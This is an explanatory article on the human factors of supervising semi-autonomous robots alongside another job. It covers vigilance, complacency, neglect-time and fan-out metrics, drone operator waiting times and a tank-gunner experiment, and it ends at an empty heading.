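# Supervising autonomous robots while doing another job

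## What it means to supervise a robot while doing another job

A semi-autonomous robot does parts of a task by itself and depends on a person for the rest. Its supervisor is the person who must notice when it needs help and then provide it, whatever their job title. Supervisors commonly have other work too. Suppose a six-metre uncrewed boat is measuring the depth of the sea ten nautical miles offshore, while its operator sits on a nearby ship checking that morning's soundings. The boat's sonar stops recording, but the boat keeps following its planned survey lines. It has no alarm to alert the operator, who looks at the boat's screen an hour later and finds that the last hour of depth data is missing.

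The mishap is imaginary. The boat comes from a planning example in the Alliance for Coastal Technologies' *ACT Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report*, which records a November 2015 meeting in Maryland of manufacturers, researchers and public agencies. The operator is busy with the soundings, which are the boat's purpose, so nobody in the scene is being careless.

Engineers distinguish robots of this kind from fully autonomous ones by how much a person takes part. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) adopts an IEEE standards committee's definitions, under which a semi-autonomous robot and a human operator plan and carry out the task together, while a fully autonomous robot does so "without human intervention" and adapts to conditions as it goes. Product names don't reliably show which kind a robot is. The Alliance for Coastal Technologies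 concluded from its meeting that the "autonomous" vessels of the time should be called "unmanned" instead, because running them safely took so much monitoring and intervention.

Supervising a robot is a form of supervisory control, which means setting goals for a machine, checking on it and stepping in, without steering it continuously. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the alertness of tank crews, the term goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who in 1970 described automation as moving people from active to supervisory control.

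The primary task is the one a person puts first when two tasks compete. Secondary and lower tasks get the attention left over. For the operator on the ship, the soundings come first, the ship's radio perhaps second, and the boat third. Rank differs from responsibility, since the operator may be fully responsible for the boat and still only glance at it occasionally. Rank can also change. An alarm would have put the boat first for a few minutes while the soundings waited, but nothing in the scene prompted that switch.

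### Attended, monitored and independent operation

Val Schmidt of the University of New Hampshire, who wrote the discussion of terminology for the Alliance for Coastal Technologies, sorted the supervision of unmanned vessels into three kinds. In attended operation, people watch the vehicle continuously and stand ready to act. This requires a constant data link, and piloting by remote control is always attended. In monitored operation, the operator makes cursory checks at regular intervals and otherwise relies to some extent on warnings from the vehicle. The vehicle must at least be able to follow a list of waypoints alone, and the operator must be near enough, with a good enough link, to take over the steering or go out to it. In independent operation, the operator reviews the vehicle's status only occasionally and relies mainly on alarms, and the vehicle may be too far away for anyone to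 reach it in time.

Under Schmidt's definition of monitored operation, the operator has “the ability to focus on other tasks”, so an operator who is busy with other work is still within the definition. An organisation that plans for monitored operation is therefore also planning for the operator to do other work, even if nobody has written down what that work is or how its priority compares with supervising the boat.

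Schmidt recommends that organisations choose the kind of supervision by weighing risk together with the surroundings and the vessel's abilities. A boat that can only follow waypoints may be acceptable in a busy harbour if someone attends it, while the same boat may need hardly any supervision on a closed reservoir. The supervision needed can also change during a mission. If the part that detects obstacles breaks, the boat might be able to carry on, but at a lower level of autonomy. It then needs closer supervision to keep the risk the same, even though the supervisor's other work has not decreased.

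The survey boat in the opening scene shows its position and some other readings on a screen, but it cannot log them or raise an alarm. Monitored operation relies on alarms, so the operator was arguably monitoring a boat that was fit only for attended operation. This mistake is easy to make because monitored and attended operation look alike when nothing goes wrong.

### Why watching is rarely the main job

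People use robots for the results they produce. At the Maryland meeting, the manufacturers' boats surveyed the approach to the town of Solomons, where nearly all the depths on the current chart came from a 1944 survey made with sounding poles. The chart showed some shoals as little as one foot deep, but the new measurements showed that most of those areas were at least a metre deep. A hydrographer pays attention to results like these and notices the boat when the data stop.

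There is also an economic reason to give supervisors other work. A robot that needs one person's full attention saves nobody's time, and the buyer pays for the machine as well as a wage. A robot that goes into a radioactive building is still worth a full-time supervisor, because the alternative is to send that person in. Developers also pay people only to watch while a system is being tested, as with the operator of the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. But when a robot is meant to save labour, the saving is the attention it frees, and the supervisor's employer will want to use that attention for other work.

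A supervisor with attention to spare can be given more robots. The US Army Research Laboratory published two experiments in which participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles and rerouted it when necessary. A person supervising three vehicles can't give any one of them full attention for long, even when supervision is the entire job. Whether that matters depends on how long each robot keeps working acceptably by itself, which researchers call its neglect time. This applies equally whether the supervisor is busy with another robot or with a patient.

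A reliable robot gives its supervisor nothing to do for long periods, and people find something to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She called pure monitoring one of the worst types of job, both very boring and very responsible. The operators relieved their boredom by doing the machine's work themselves. A supervisor who also runs a ward or a farm already has other work to do during these periods.

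### Limits of human attention

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening around the robot, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A presentation by the firm SA Technologies lays out human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1988 definition as three levels, which are perception, comprehension and projection. Each level depends on the one before it. The survey operator never perceived that the sonar had stopped, so could not work out what that meant or predict what would follow.

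This kind of knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time mainly to form predictions and decisions that would be useful later, rather than to collect readings. This is an observation, not an experiment, but it gives a rough idea of how long people need. Someone who turns from another job to a robot in trouble may have only seconds, whereas these operators took many minutes even though they knew their plant well.

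People detect fewer rare events the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines as their watch went on, although they were well trained and motivated. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth began working on the problem in 1943 and built a simulated radar display, the Clock Test, to study it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that his subjects' accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of some 75 years of such work, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had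 no effect, so reminding an operator to stay alert may not help.

Researchers still disagree about what declines during a long watch. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to the problem around 1960, separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is d′ = (μₛ − μₙ)/σ, where μₛ and μₙ are the average strength of the observer's impression with and without a signal, and σ is the spread of those impressions. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the observer reports a signal. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate revive another explanation, also from 1963, that the observer has stopped attending to the display. Such an observer reports fewer real signals and raises fewer false alarms, so the data look much like a mixture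 of the other two effects.

A supervisor with another job is normally looking elsewhere, so the laboratory figures don't apply directly. In one respect they may be too pessimistic, because the targets in these experiments were brief, whereas a robot that has stopped usually stays stopped until somebody looks. The finding that people detect rarer signals less accurately and more slowly applies better. Making a robot more dependable therefore also makes each remaining failure harder to catch.

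The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform worse when they must take over from automation they were not actively controlling. Someone steering a machine continuously learns what state it is in from how it responds to each movement, whereas someone watching may get the same information but does not have to use it. In an early test, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a specialist, and then the program failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness. The experimenters thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, and they found that how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

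Automation complacency is checking a machine too little because it has usually worked. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiment. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions and missed some of them. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at catching what it missed. The routine's consistency caused the complacency, and even a consistently mediocre routine could cause it. The common explanation that people relax because a machine is good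 therefore fits the result only loosely.

When monitoring was the only task, the same experimenters found that people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This is the most directly relevant finding in this early work for supervisors with a second job, because the lapse appeared only when people also had to manage steering and fuel. The finding also seems to conflict with Mackworth's results. However, the sessions lasted only thirty minutes, about the time it takes for most of the vigilance decrement to appear, so good detection in them is weak evidence about a whole shift. Supervisors stop checking when they have plenty of other work, but they also tire of watching when it is their only task.

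### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge connected several of these limits in a paper on process plants and flight decks. She argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks designers don't know how to automate, which are essentially checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

People are bad at this checking, so engineers add alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, nobody can verify a computer's decisions as they happen if it decides faster than a person and uses more factors. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, even though the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good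 enough.

Citing Mackworth, she wrote that it is impossible to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour, and therefore "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults. This overstates the evidence, which shows a drop in detection of about 10 percent in half an hour. Her conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because a plant where missing one fault in ten is unacceptable still needs the alarm.

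The half of Bainbridge's argument about taking over control holds up better. Physical skills fade without use, especially the feel for how much to correct and when. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings around the target. A veteran who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again, and so can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction a moment ago. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to save the process, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Because something unusual is wrong by the time an operator has to take over, she wrote that the operator should have more skill and a lighter workload than average.

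Someone with another job meets neither condition. The survey operator was already busy with the soundings, and any call would have added to that work. As for skill, Bainbridge worried that once manual operators retired, their successors would never have run the plant by hand. Many people who supervise robots also start without manual experience. A nurse, for example, has never driven the delivery cart, and driving it isn't part of her job. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the consequence: unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

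Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. She also suggested that the system shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Many robots can do this, unlike an aircraft in flight, and it changes the supervisor's problem a good deal because a robot that stops safely causes a delay instead of harm. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, so an employer who buys a robot to free staff for other work may still have to spend heavily on training them to supervise it.

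### Not noticing, and responding badly

A robot can go without the help it needs because its supervisor does not notice the problem, or because the supervisor notices but responds late or wrongly. The survey operator did not notice. Even if an alarm had sounded at once, the gap in the survey might have been just as long if the operator had finished the current file before turning to the boat, or had restarted the sonar with the wrong settings.

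Complacency and lapses in vigilance mostly affect whether a supervisor notices a problem. The out-of-the-loop problem and faded skill affect the response, and poor situation awareness can impair either. These problems therefore need different remedies. A louder alarm gets the supervisor's attention but doesn't teach them what to do next, and Bainbridge warned that many flashing red lights confuse people more than they help. Training improves the response, but the supervisor may still fail to notice the problem.

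Anyone measuring supervision has to distinguish noticing a fault late from fixing it slowly. A log that records only when the fault occurred and when it was repaired gives only the total delay, which was an hour for the boat. The supervisor could have gone fifty-nine minutes without looking and then fixed the sonar in one, or looked after a minute and spent the rest of the hour fumbling with it. To tell which happened, an investigator also needs a record of when the supervisor first knew of the fault.

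## Measuring how long a robot can be left alone

The operator of the survey boat looked at its screen after an hour. Whether that was too long depends on how long such a boat usually keeps doing useful work by itself. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, including Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and Jacob Crandall, began to measure times of this kind. They neglected a robot for a set time, such as ten or sixty seconds, and recorded what happened to it. They mostly wanted to find out how many robots one person could run at once, so their measurements only partly apply to a nurse with a single delivery cart.

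### From a curve to a neglect time

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use an imaginary robot to explain the neglect curve, which plots a robot's average performance against the time since a person last attended to it. The robot accepts a compass direction and a distance, drives until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle, and then waits for another instruction. Its performance at any moment is its speed toward the target. On a single run this speed stays level and then drops to zero, but the obstacles lie at different distances from run to run, so the average over many runs falls gradually. The curve falls sooner where trees and rocks are closer together.

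Getting a single number from the curve requires choosing the lowest acceptable performance. The neglect time is the time at which the curve crosses that threshold. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) points out that a higher threshold shortens the same robot's neglect time. A neglect time therefore means little unless the threshold and the robot's surroundings are reported with it.

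Because the curve is an average, a person who stays away for the whole neglect time may return to a robot that has already stopped. With the threshold at half speed, the imaginary robot's neglect time ends when half of all runs have stopped. If stopping times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 s and a standard deviation of 20 s, that neglect time is 60 s, but a supervisor who wants a 90 percent chance of finding the robot still moving must come back within about 34 s. Crandall and colleagues mention 90 percent confidence as an alternative way to set the threshold, but leave it to future work. It looks like the better choice for someone who can check only now and then.

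Neglect time also doesn't measure how well the robot works before it crosses the threshold. One robot may run at full speed for 59 s and stop in the sixtieth, while another slows steadily for a minute, and both have the same neglect time. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, therefore add the robot's average performance while nobody attends to it, (1/NT) ∫ E[P(t)] dt from t = 0 to t = NT, where NT is the neglect time, P(t) is performance t seconds after the person turns away, and E is the expected value.

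A long neglect time is not always a good sign. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of slowing a robot down, which lengthens its neglect time because the robot takes longer to reach the next tree. The supervisor gets more free time, but the robot gets less done.

### Attention demand, free time and fan-out

The other quantity in the model is interaction time, which Crandall and colleagues define as the expected time a person must spend with a robot to bring it to peak performance. It covers working out what has happened and deciding what to do as well as giving the instruction. With IT for interaction time and NT for neglect time, three measures follow:

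Robot attention demand: RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

Free time: FT = 1 − RAD

Fan-out: FO = 1 / RAD = 1 + NT / IT

Robot attention demand is the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up, and free time is the fraction left over. Fan-out is the number of similar robots one person could in principle keep working. It equals NT / IT + 1, where NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. The 1 stands for the robot the person has just dealt with, and NT / IT is the number of others they can deal with before the first one needs them again.

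A robot with a neglect time of 60 s and an interaction time of 15 s has an attention demand of 15/75, or 0.2, which gives free time of 0.8 and a fan-out of 5. One person could attend to five such robots in turn, spending 15 s on each, and would finish with the fifth just as the first robot's neglect time ran out.

Suppose one of these robots has a supervisor whose other job lets them visit it only every 300 s. Each visit takes 15 s, and the robot then works for 60 s. If it stops when its neglect time ends, it stands idle for the remaining 225 s, or three quarters of the time. The formula gives this supervisor 80 percent free time, and they actually spend only 5 percent of their time on the robot. The robot is still idle for so long because it can work alone for only one minute, while the other job needs nearly five minutes at a stretch.

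The robot would need a neglect time of at least 285 s to keep working between these visits. A robot with a neglect time of 300 s and an interaction time of 75 s has the same attention demand and fan-out as the first one, and it would never be idle on this schedule. But each visit would take 75 s away from the other job, and some jobs can't be interrupted for that long. A busy supervisor needs to know the two times separately, because their ratio is the same for both robots.

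Crandall and colleagues also describe a test for mixed teams that suits this case better. A robot passes if its neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. If we count the other job as another team member that needs 285 s at a time, the robot with a neglect time of 60 s fails. Crandall and colleagues did not apply the test to other jobs, but they expected their pairs of times to be useful for multitasking in general and said the predictions would need to be verified.

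### Filling the neglect periods

Interaction time is hard to measure with a stopwatch because most of it is spent thinking. Olsen and Goodrich proposed giving the person a side task while they guide the robot. The more of the side task they finish without slowing the robot, the less attention the robot takes. Their example is counting purple-tailed bullfinches in the trees along the route, and they list mental arithmetic, phone conversations and e-mail as more practical choices. If the side task measured free time exactly, then IT = NT × (1 − FT) / FT, which for the robot above gives 60 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 15 s. An arithmetic score is only a proxy for free time, so in practice the method can rank two interfaces but can't give the true interaction time for either in seconds.

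A side task can also force people to neglect a robot for a set period, as it did in the group's largest study of neglect. *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2003) gives the fullest account. Forty undergraduates who had never driven the robots guided simulated ones through mazes, and the software set a new goal whenever a robot reached its current one. Each student used two of three control schemes. In teleoperation, they steered with a joystick while the robot avoided obstacles. In the point-to-point scheme, they told the robot what to do at the next intersection, such as turn right. In the scripted scheme, they placed a trail of markers on a map for the robot to follow.

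When a student had finished with a robot, the software kept them from using it again for 10 to 60 s in the scripted scheme, 5 to 30 s in the point-to-point scheme and 10 s in teleoperation. During that time they looked after a second robot or, if both robots were off limits, added and subtracted two-digit numbers. In teleoperation, students had little reason to let go of the joystick, so the software ended their turn after ten seconds. The study had 120 ten-minute sessions: 15 with teleoperation, 48 with the point-to-point scheme and 57 with scripts.

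Performance was the robot's speed of approach to the goal along the shortest route, divided by its top speed. In mazes that scored 0.35 on the group's 0-to-1 complexity scale, a scripted robot was still working at about 40 percent of capacity after 30 s of neglect, while teleoperated and point-to-point robots had fallen to zero or close to it. Teleoperated robots recovered fastest, reaching their peak within a few seconds of the student's return, and the others took about ten seconds longer. To hold average performance at about 0.30, a student had to attend to a teleoperated robot almost constantly, and a scripted robot needed much less attention than a point-to-point one. In easy mazes the choice was less clear, because point-to-point robots performed better than scripted ones but took more of the student's time.

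A smaller study with a real robot made the result even less clear. Crandall and colleagues put a Pioneer II, a wheeled research robot, in a condemned building with scattered boxes. Eight students guided it and played Tetris during the neglect periods. The scripted scheme again tolerated neglect better, but the point-to-point scheme now reached higher performance. The robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise, so a marker on the map did not always lead it to the right spot in the building. A neglect time measured in a simulator may therefore be a poor estimate for a real robot using the same control scheme.

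The studies have a larger limitation for anyone with a second job. In the forty-person study, software told the students when to return to a robot, so they never had to remember it or notice that it was stuck. Looking after the robot was also their primary task, and arithmetic was secondary. On a hospital ward, or in a tank where gunnery comes first, those priorities are reversed. Arithmetic is also easy to interrupt. Crandall and colleagues did not examine how different side tasks change the interaction time, and a person who has been adding numbers for twenty seconds can probably refocus on the robot faster than one who has been calming a patient. The study shows how quickly a neglected robot's performance declines, but not how late its supervisor would return, because the experimenters fixed that in advance.

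### What people do with robots they don't trust

The group's first method of measuring neglect time for teams of robots involved no users. The researchers placed a robot at random in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or stopped making progress. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) reports that the resulting times were consistently too long. Videotapes of people using the robots showed two of the reasons. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end. They also often doubted that it could sort out small problems, so they gave it nearer goals than it could have managed, which shortened its neglect time in practice.

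Olsen and Wood switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a person's command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. Fan-out is AT / IT, where IT is the interaction time. AT equals O × IT + NT, where O is the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is also working and NT is the neglect time. A car moves while its driver steers, so O is 1, and its neglect time is so short that one person can drive only one car. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup and then runs for months, so O is 0 and the fan-out is very high.

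Olsen and Wood tested the formula by holding races. Paid volunteers in earlier trials had let the time run out without trying very hard, so they seated eight people in a room together and offered prizes. Each person had 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and had to find 10 targets in a maze that stayed dark until a robot had visited it. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at any moment. The robots all had the same controls but handled obstacles differently. A simple robot stopped at any obstacle, a bouncing robot slid past obstacles but got stuck in dead ends, and a planning robot worked out a route around whatever lay within range of its sensors.

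| Robot | Share of maze covered by obstacles | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The last column is activity time divided by fan-out. Olsen and Wood call it interaction effort because they could not check it against a real interaction time. If the formula is right, robots with the same controls should all need the same effort, and in these two tests the differences between robot types were not statistically significant. Fan-out also depended heavily on the surroundings. The planning robot's fan-out rose from 5.11 to 9.09 when the maze had fewer obstacles, though the robot and the screen were unchanged. In a third test,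 a smaller display forced people to scroll, and the results fit the formula less well. Effort rose by about 25 percent for the bouncing and planning robots but by 46 percent for the simple ones, although all three still had the same controls. Fan-out for the simple robots had dropped to 1.12, and Olsen and Wood saw that at this level people spent their time giving commands to one robot and did very little planning.

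Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed in a fourth test. As the bouncing robots went from the slowest setting to the fastest, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, as expected, but effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53, even though the controls had not changed. Olsen and Wood think that a person with fewer robots running spends less time watching over them and recalling what each one was doing. If they are right, interaction time grows with the number of things a person looks after, and a fan-out calculated from a robot tested by itself will be too high. The fastest simple robots had a measured fan-out of 0.89, so people could not keep even one running all the time.

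### Robots that affect each other, and the cost of switching

The fan-out formula applies to independent robots, meaning that no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance. Crandall and colleagues tested what happens when robots are not quite independent. They measured neglect and interaction times with one group of 13 people and used those times to predict how fast a second group of 24 would collect nine goals with three robots. Some of the robots used the point-to-point scheme and others explored a chosen region by themselves. In simple mazes the predicted times came close to the real ones, although there was too little data for statistical significance. In complex mazes with two or three point-to-point robots, people finished much sooner than predicted.

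Because any robot could collect any goal, the operators reduced their workload by parking robots in different parts of the maze, waiting for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignoring the rest. In this case, the assumption of independence made the model's predictions too pessimistic, though it can also make them too optimistic. In Olsen and Wood's early trials, all the robots started in one corner and got in each other's way, so fan-out was low however good the controls were. Despite the errors, the model ranked the teams in almost the right order, which is enough for a designer choosing between them.

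Switching between tasks is harder to include in the basic formula. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, getting to know its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan through the controls. They suspect that the second step limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. This step is also needed when a person supervises just one robot alongside another task, because the robot's situation has changed while they were away. In Crandall and colleagues' curves, it appears as a short delay in which performance keeps falling after the person has turned back. The supervisor therefore has to return some seconds before performance reaches the threshold, and the formula has no separate term for those seconds.

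### Time spent waiting

A fan-out of 5 also depends on the person attending to each robot the moment its neglect time runs out. Mary Cummings of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Paul Mitchell of General Electric worked out what happens when they don't. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, distinguish two delays before an interaction begins. A robot may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one (WTQ), or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything (WTSA, for lost situation awareness). Adding up every delay of either kind gives the waiting time WT, and fan-out becomes

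FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A third delay, the time a robot waits while the operator works on its problem, is already part of IT.

To measure these delays, they had twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened, approved the arming and firing of weapons, and, as a secondary task, answered occasional questions from a simulated commander. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the planning display, which ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

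On average, a drone waited 81.5 s during the interaction itself, 35.0 s in queues, and 263.7 s because the operator had not noticed that it needed attention. Unnoticed needs accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. Typically, an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, or let one fly into a dangerous area without redirecting it. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator in the busier session by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version, which left the operator with the least to do.

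The display meant to help most with planning did badly. It highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators who had it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, which was in effect a second job, and lost track of the drones. In the busier session, their queues were longer than with the plainer graphical display or the most automated one.

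Cummings and Mitchell tested only twelve people across four displays, and they warn against generalising from so few. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so its timings in seconds should not be applied to real drones. Their figure for unnoticed needs, though large, may still be too low for people who have other work, because they counted a need as unnoticed only when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing at all. A nurse who is dressing a wound and doesn't know that the cart is stuck is not idle, so her delay would not count. It would not count as a queue either, because they recorded a queue only when the operator went straight from one drone to the next.

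The corrected formula gives a more sensible answer for the robot that gets a visit every 300 s. With WT = 225 s, fan-out drops from 5 to 60/240 + 1, or 1.25. However long the robot waits, though, the result can never drop below 1, because the formula always counts one robot as working. Olsen and Wood's figure of 0.89 shows that fan-out can be below 1 even when people are trying to win a race. For a person with one robot and another job, a more useful measure is the share of time the robot spends working, NT / (IT + NT + WT). If the robot stands still while the person attends to it, that share is 0.8 when help comes at once and 0.2 when visits are five minutes apart.

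Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues (2006), in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, recommend neglect time as a shared measure of how independent a robot is, but warn that it combines the effects of the task, the robot, the interface and the user, so it can't explain why a robot fails. They also propose measuring the delay between a robot's request for help and the operator's response, and suggest dividing it into the time needed to deliver the request, notice it, understand the situation and make a plan, and carry out the plan. This would distinguish a supervisor who looks too late from one who struggles with the settings. It doesn't account for a supervisor who notices the request immediately but first finishes something more important or, with a fleet of cars, answers another car.

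## Tank gunners who also manage a robot

In the early 2000s, the US Army considered having tank gunners also run a robot, although a gunner nearly always has something more urgent to do. The Army was planning a lighter tank, the Mounted Combat System, for smaller units. *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload* (Joyner, 2006) describes the planned platoon as three of these tanks, each with a commander, a gunner and a driver, and one uncrewed Armed Reconnaissance Vehicle. The plan included no dedicated operator for that vehicle, so one of the nine soldiers would have to run it alongside their own job.

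### Why the gunner

In 2005 an analyst named Mitchell modelled the crew's workload with IMPRINT, software that simulates how people cope with sets of tasks. According to Joyner's summary, Mitchell assigned the robot's tasks to the driver and to the gunner and looked for moments when each crew member had too much to do. The gunner had the fewest such moments, and so seemed the best choice. But at some points in the model the gunner set aside the primary tasks of looking for targets and firing at them to deal with the robot. The rest of the crew depend on the gunner to spot threats close to the vehicle, which the Army calls local security.

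The gunner had the fewest overloads in the crew but might still not have enough attention to spare for a robot. A 2003 analysis with the same software had already led the Army to raise the planned crew from two to three, because two soldiers were too few for a combat vehicle, so the crew probably had little spare capacity even without a robot. Mitchell's finding was also a prediction from a model, and the Army Research Laboratory wanted to see what people would actually do.

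### Gunnery with three kinds of robot work

Carla Joyner ran the experiment for a master's thesis at the University of Central Florida, with help from Jessie Chen of the Army Research Laboratory. Twenty students, 17 men and 3 women with an average age of 22, sat at two screens side by side. The right-hand screen showed the view from a tank travelling along a 4.3 km route for about 15 minutes. The students used a joystick to turn the view, zoom in and fire. Along the route, they had to fire at ten enemy targets and report ten neutral ones aloud. The experimenter sometimes also ordered them to fire at a target beyond their line of sight.

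The left-hand screen was for a robot searching elsewhere for enemy soldiers and tanks. Meanwhile, a synthetic voice asked a question roughly every 33 seconds, to imitate conversation with the crew. Some were about directions, such as where the enemy was relative to the robot. Others tested whether the student remembered which radio call signs were theirs.

Every student did the gunnery task by itself and in combination with each of three robot tasks. In the monitoring condition, the robot followed its route without stopping, and the student only watched its video and reported targets aloud. In the semi-autonomous condition, the robot drove itself and stopped at set points to scan its surroundings. Software picked out possible targets, and the student checked the images, marked each target on a map, labelled it and sent a report. In the remote-steering condition, the student drove the robot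 with a joystick, found targets without the software's help and reported them in the same way.

| Condition | Gunnery targets found, out of 20 | Human targets found with the robot | Crew questions answered correctly | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunnery alone | 13.60 | – | 92.5% | 22.35 |
| Monitoring video | 12.20 | 63.0% | 92.1% | 29.05 |
| Managing a semi-autonomous robot | 9.98 | 52.2% | 85.5% | 35.50 |
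| Steering remotely | 9.33 | 62.0% | 85.9% | 43.02 |

The workload scores come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was. The robot column leaves out vehicles because students who were only monitoring didn't report any.

The students acting as gunners found 27 percent fewer targets when they managed the semi-autonomous robot than when they had no robot, and 31 percent fewer when they steered it. Letting the robot drive itself therefore helped them find only about two thirds of a target more per session. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, describe the experiment more favourably, writing that people with semi-autonomous robots could concentrate on complex tasks while simply monitoring the robots and stepping in only when necessary. That description combines two separate conditions, since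 the students who simply monitored a robot never had to step in, and those who did have to step in found over a quarter fewer targets.

Students also did worse at the robot task when they had gunnery to do. For comparison, half of them also managed the semi-autonomous robot without gunnery, and the other half steered the robot remotely without gunnery. Adding gunnery lowered the share of targets found with the semi-autonomous robot from 80.1 to 67.5 percent. With remote steering, the share fell from 81.9 to 74.2 percent, which could easily be chance in such a small group. Students doing both jobs completed an average of 4.35 of the robot's six checkpoints, whichever way they controlled it. Without gunnery, they completed about 5.4 with the semi-autonomous robot and all six with remote steering.

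Joyner had expected students to do better with the semi-autonomous robot than with the steered one, but they tended to find fewer targets with it. The difference came mostly from the stretches between scanning points, where they found 34.5 percent of the targets with the semi-autonomous robot and 51.9 percent when steering. At the scanning points, the two conditions did not differ significantly. She suspected that students with the semi-autonomous robot waited for the sound that announced a possible target and paid little attention to the video in between, which would be automation complacency. But students who were steering had to watch the road anyway, which could explain the difference without complacency.

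When the robot's surroundings contained three neutral people or vehicles for every target instead of one, students found 7 or 8 percentage points fewer of the robot's targets, but surprisingly, their gunnery did not get significantly worse. Perhaps they gave the robot a fixed share of their attention, so the added clutter hurt their results on the robot task rather than their gunnery. This is a guess, because Joyner did not record response times or how long students spent on each task. Without those measurements, we also can't tell whether the gunners never looked toward the targets they missed or looked too late.

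### The cost of only watching

Students who only monitored the robot's video found 1.4 fewer gunnery targets than they did without a robot, or about 10 percent fewer. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .058). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to nearly three fewer targets, so the loss could be large enough to matter in combat. Workload clearly rose, from 22.35 to 29.05 (p = .006), while answers to the crew questions hardly changed.

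Watching a robot therefore probably does make gunnery slightly worse. Fan-out calculations would not include this effect, because a robot that needs no commands has an interaction time of zero, but the students evidently found that watching one took effort. A second experiment by Chen, described below, again found better gunnery with monitoring than with managing or steering, but it had no gunnery-only condition, so it can't show whether monitoring is worse than gunnery alone.

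The average may also hide differences between people. Joyner gave the students a test of spatial orientation, and high scorers found more gunnery targets overall. When monitoring was added, high scorers found 0.7 fewer targets and low scorers found 2.2 fewer. The gap is large, but the test for an interaction was not significant, so the gap might be due to chance.

Her advice was to restrict gunners to monitoring in high-risk settings, or to let another crew member take over the robot while the gunner is fighting. A gunner who only monitors the robot can't help if it gets stuck, so under the first suggestion someone else would still have to do the rest of the supervisor's job. The second looks more promising, but she had found no research on it. It would also depend on the commander or driver having time to spare while the tank is under attack.

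### Cueing the gunner by touch

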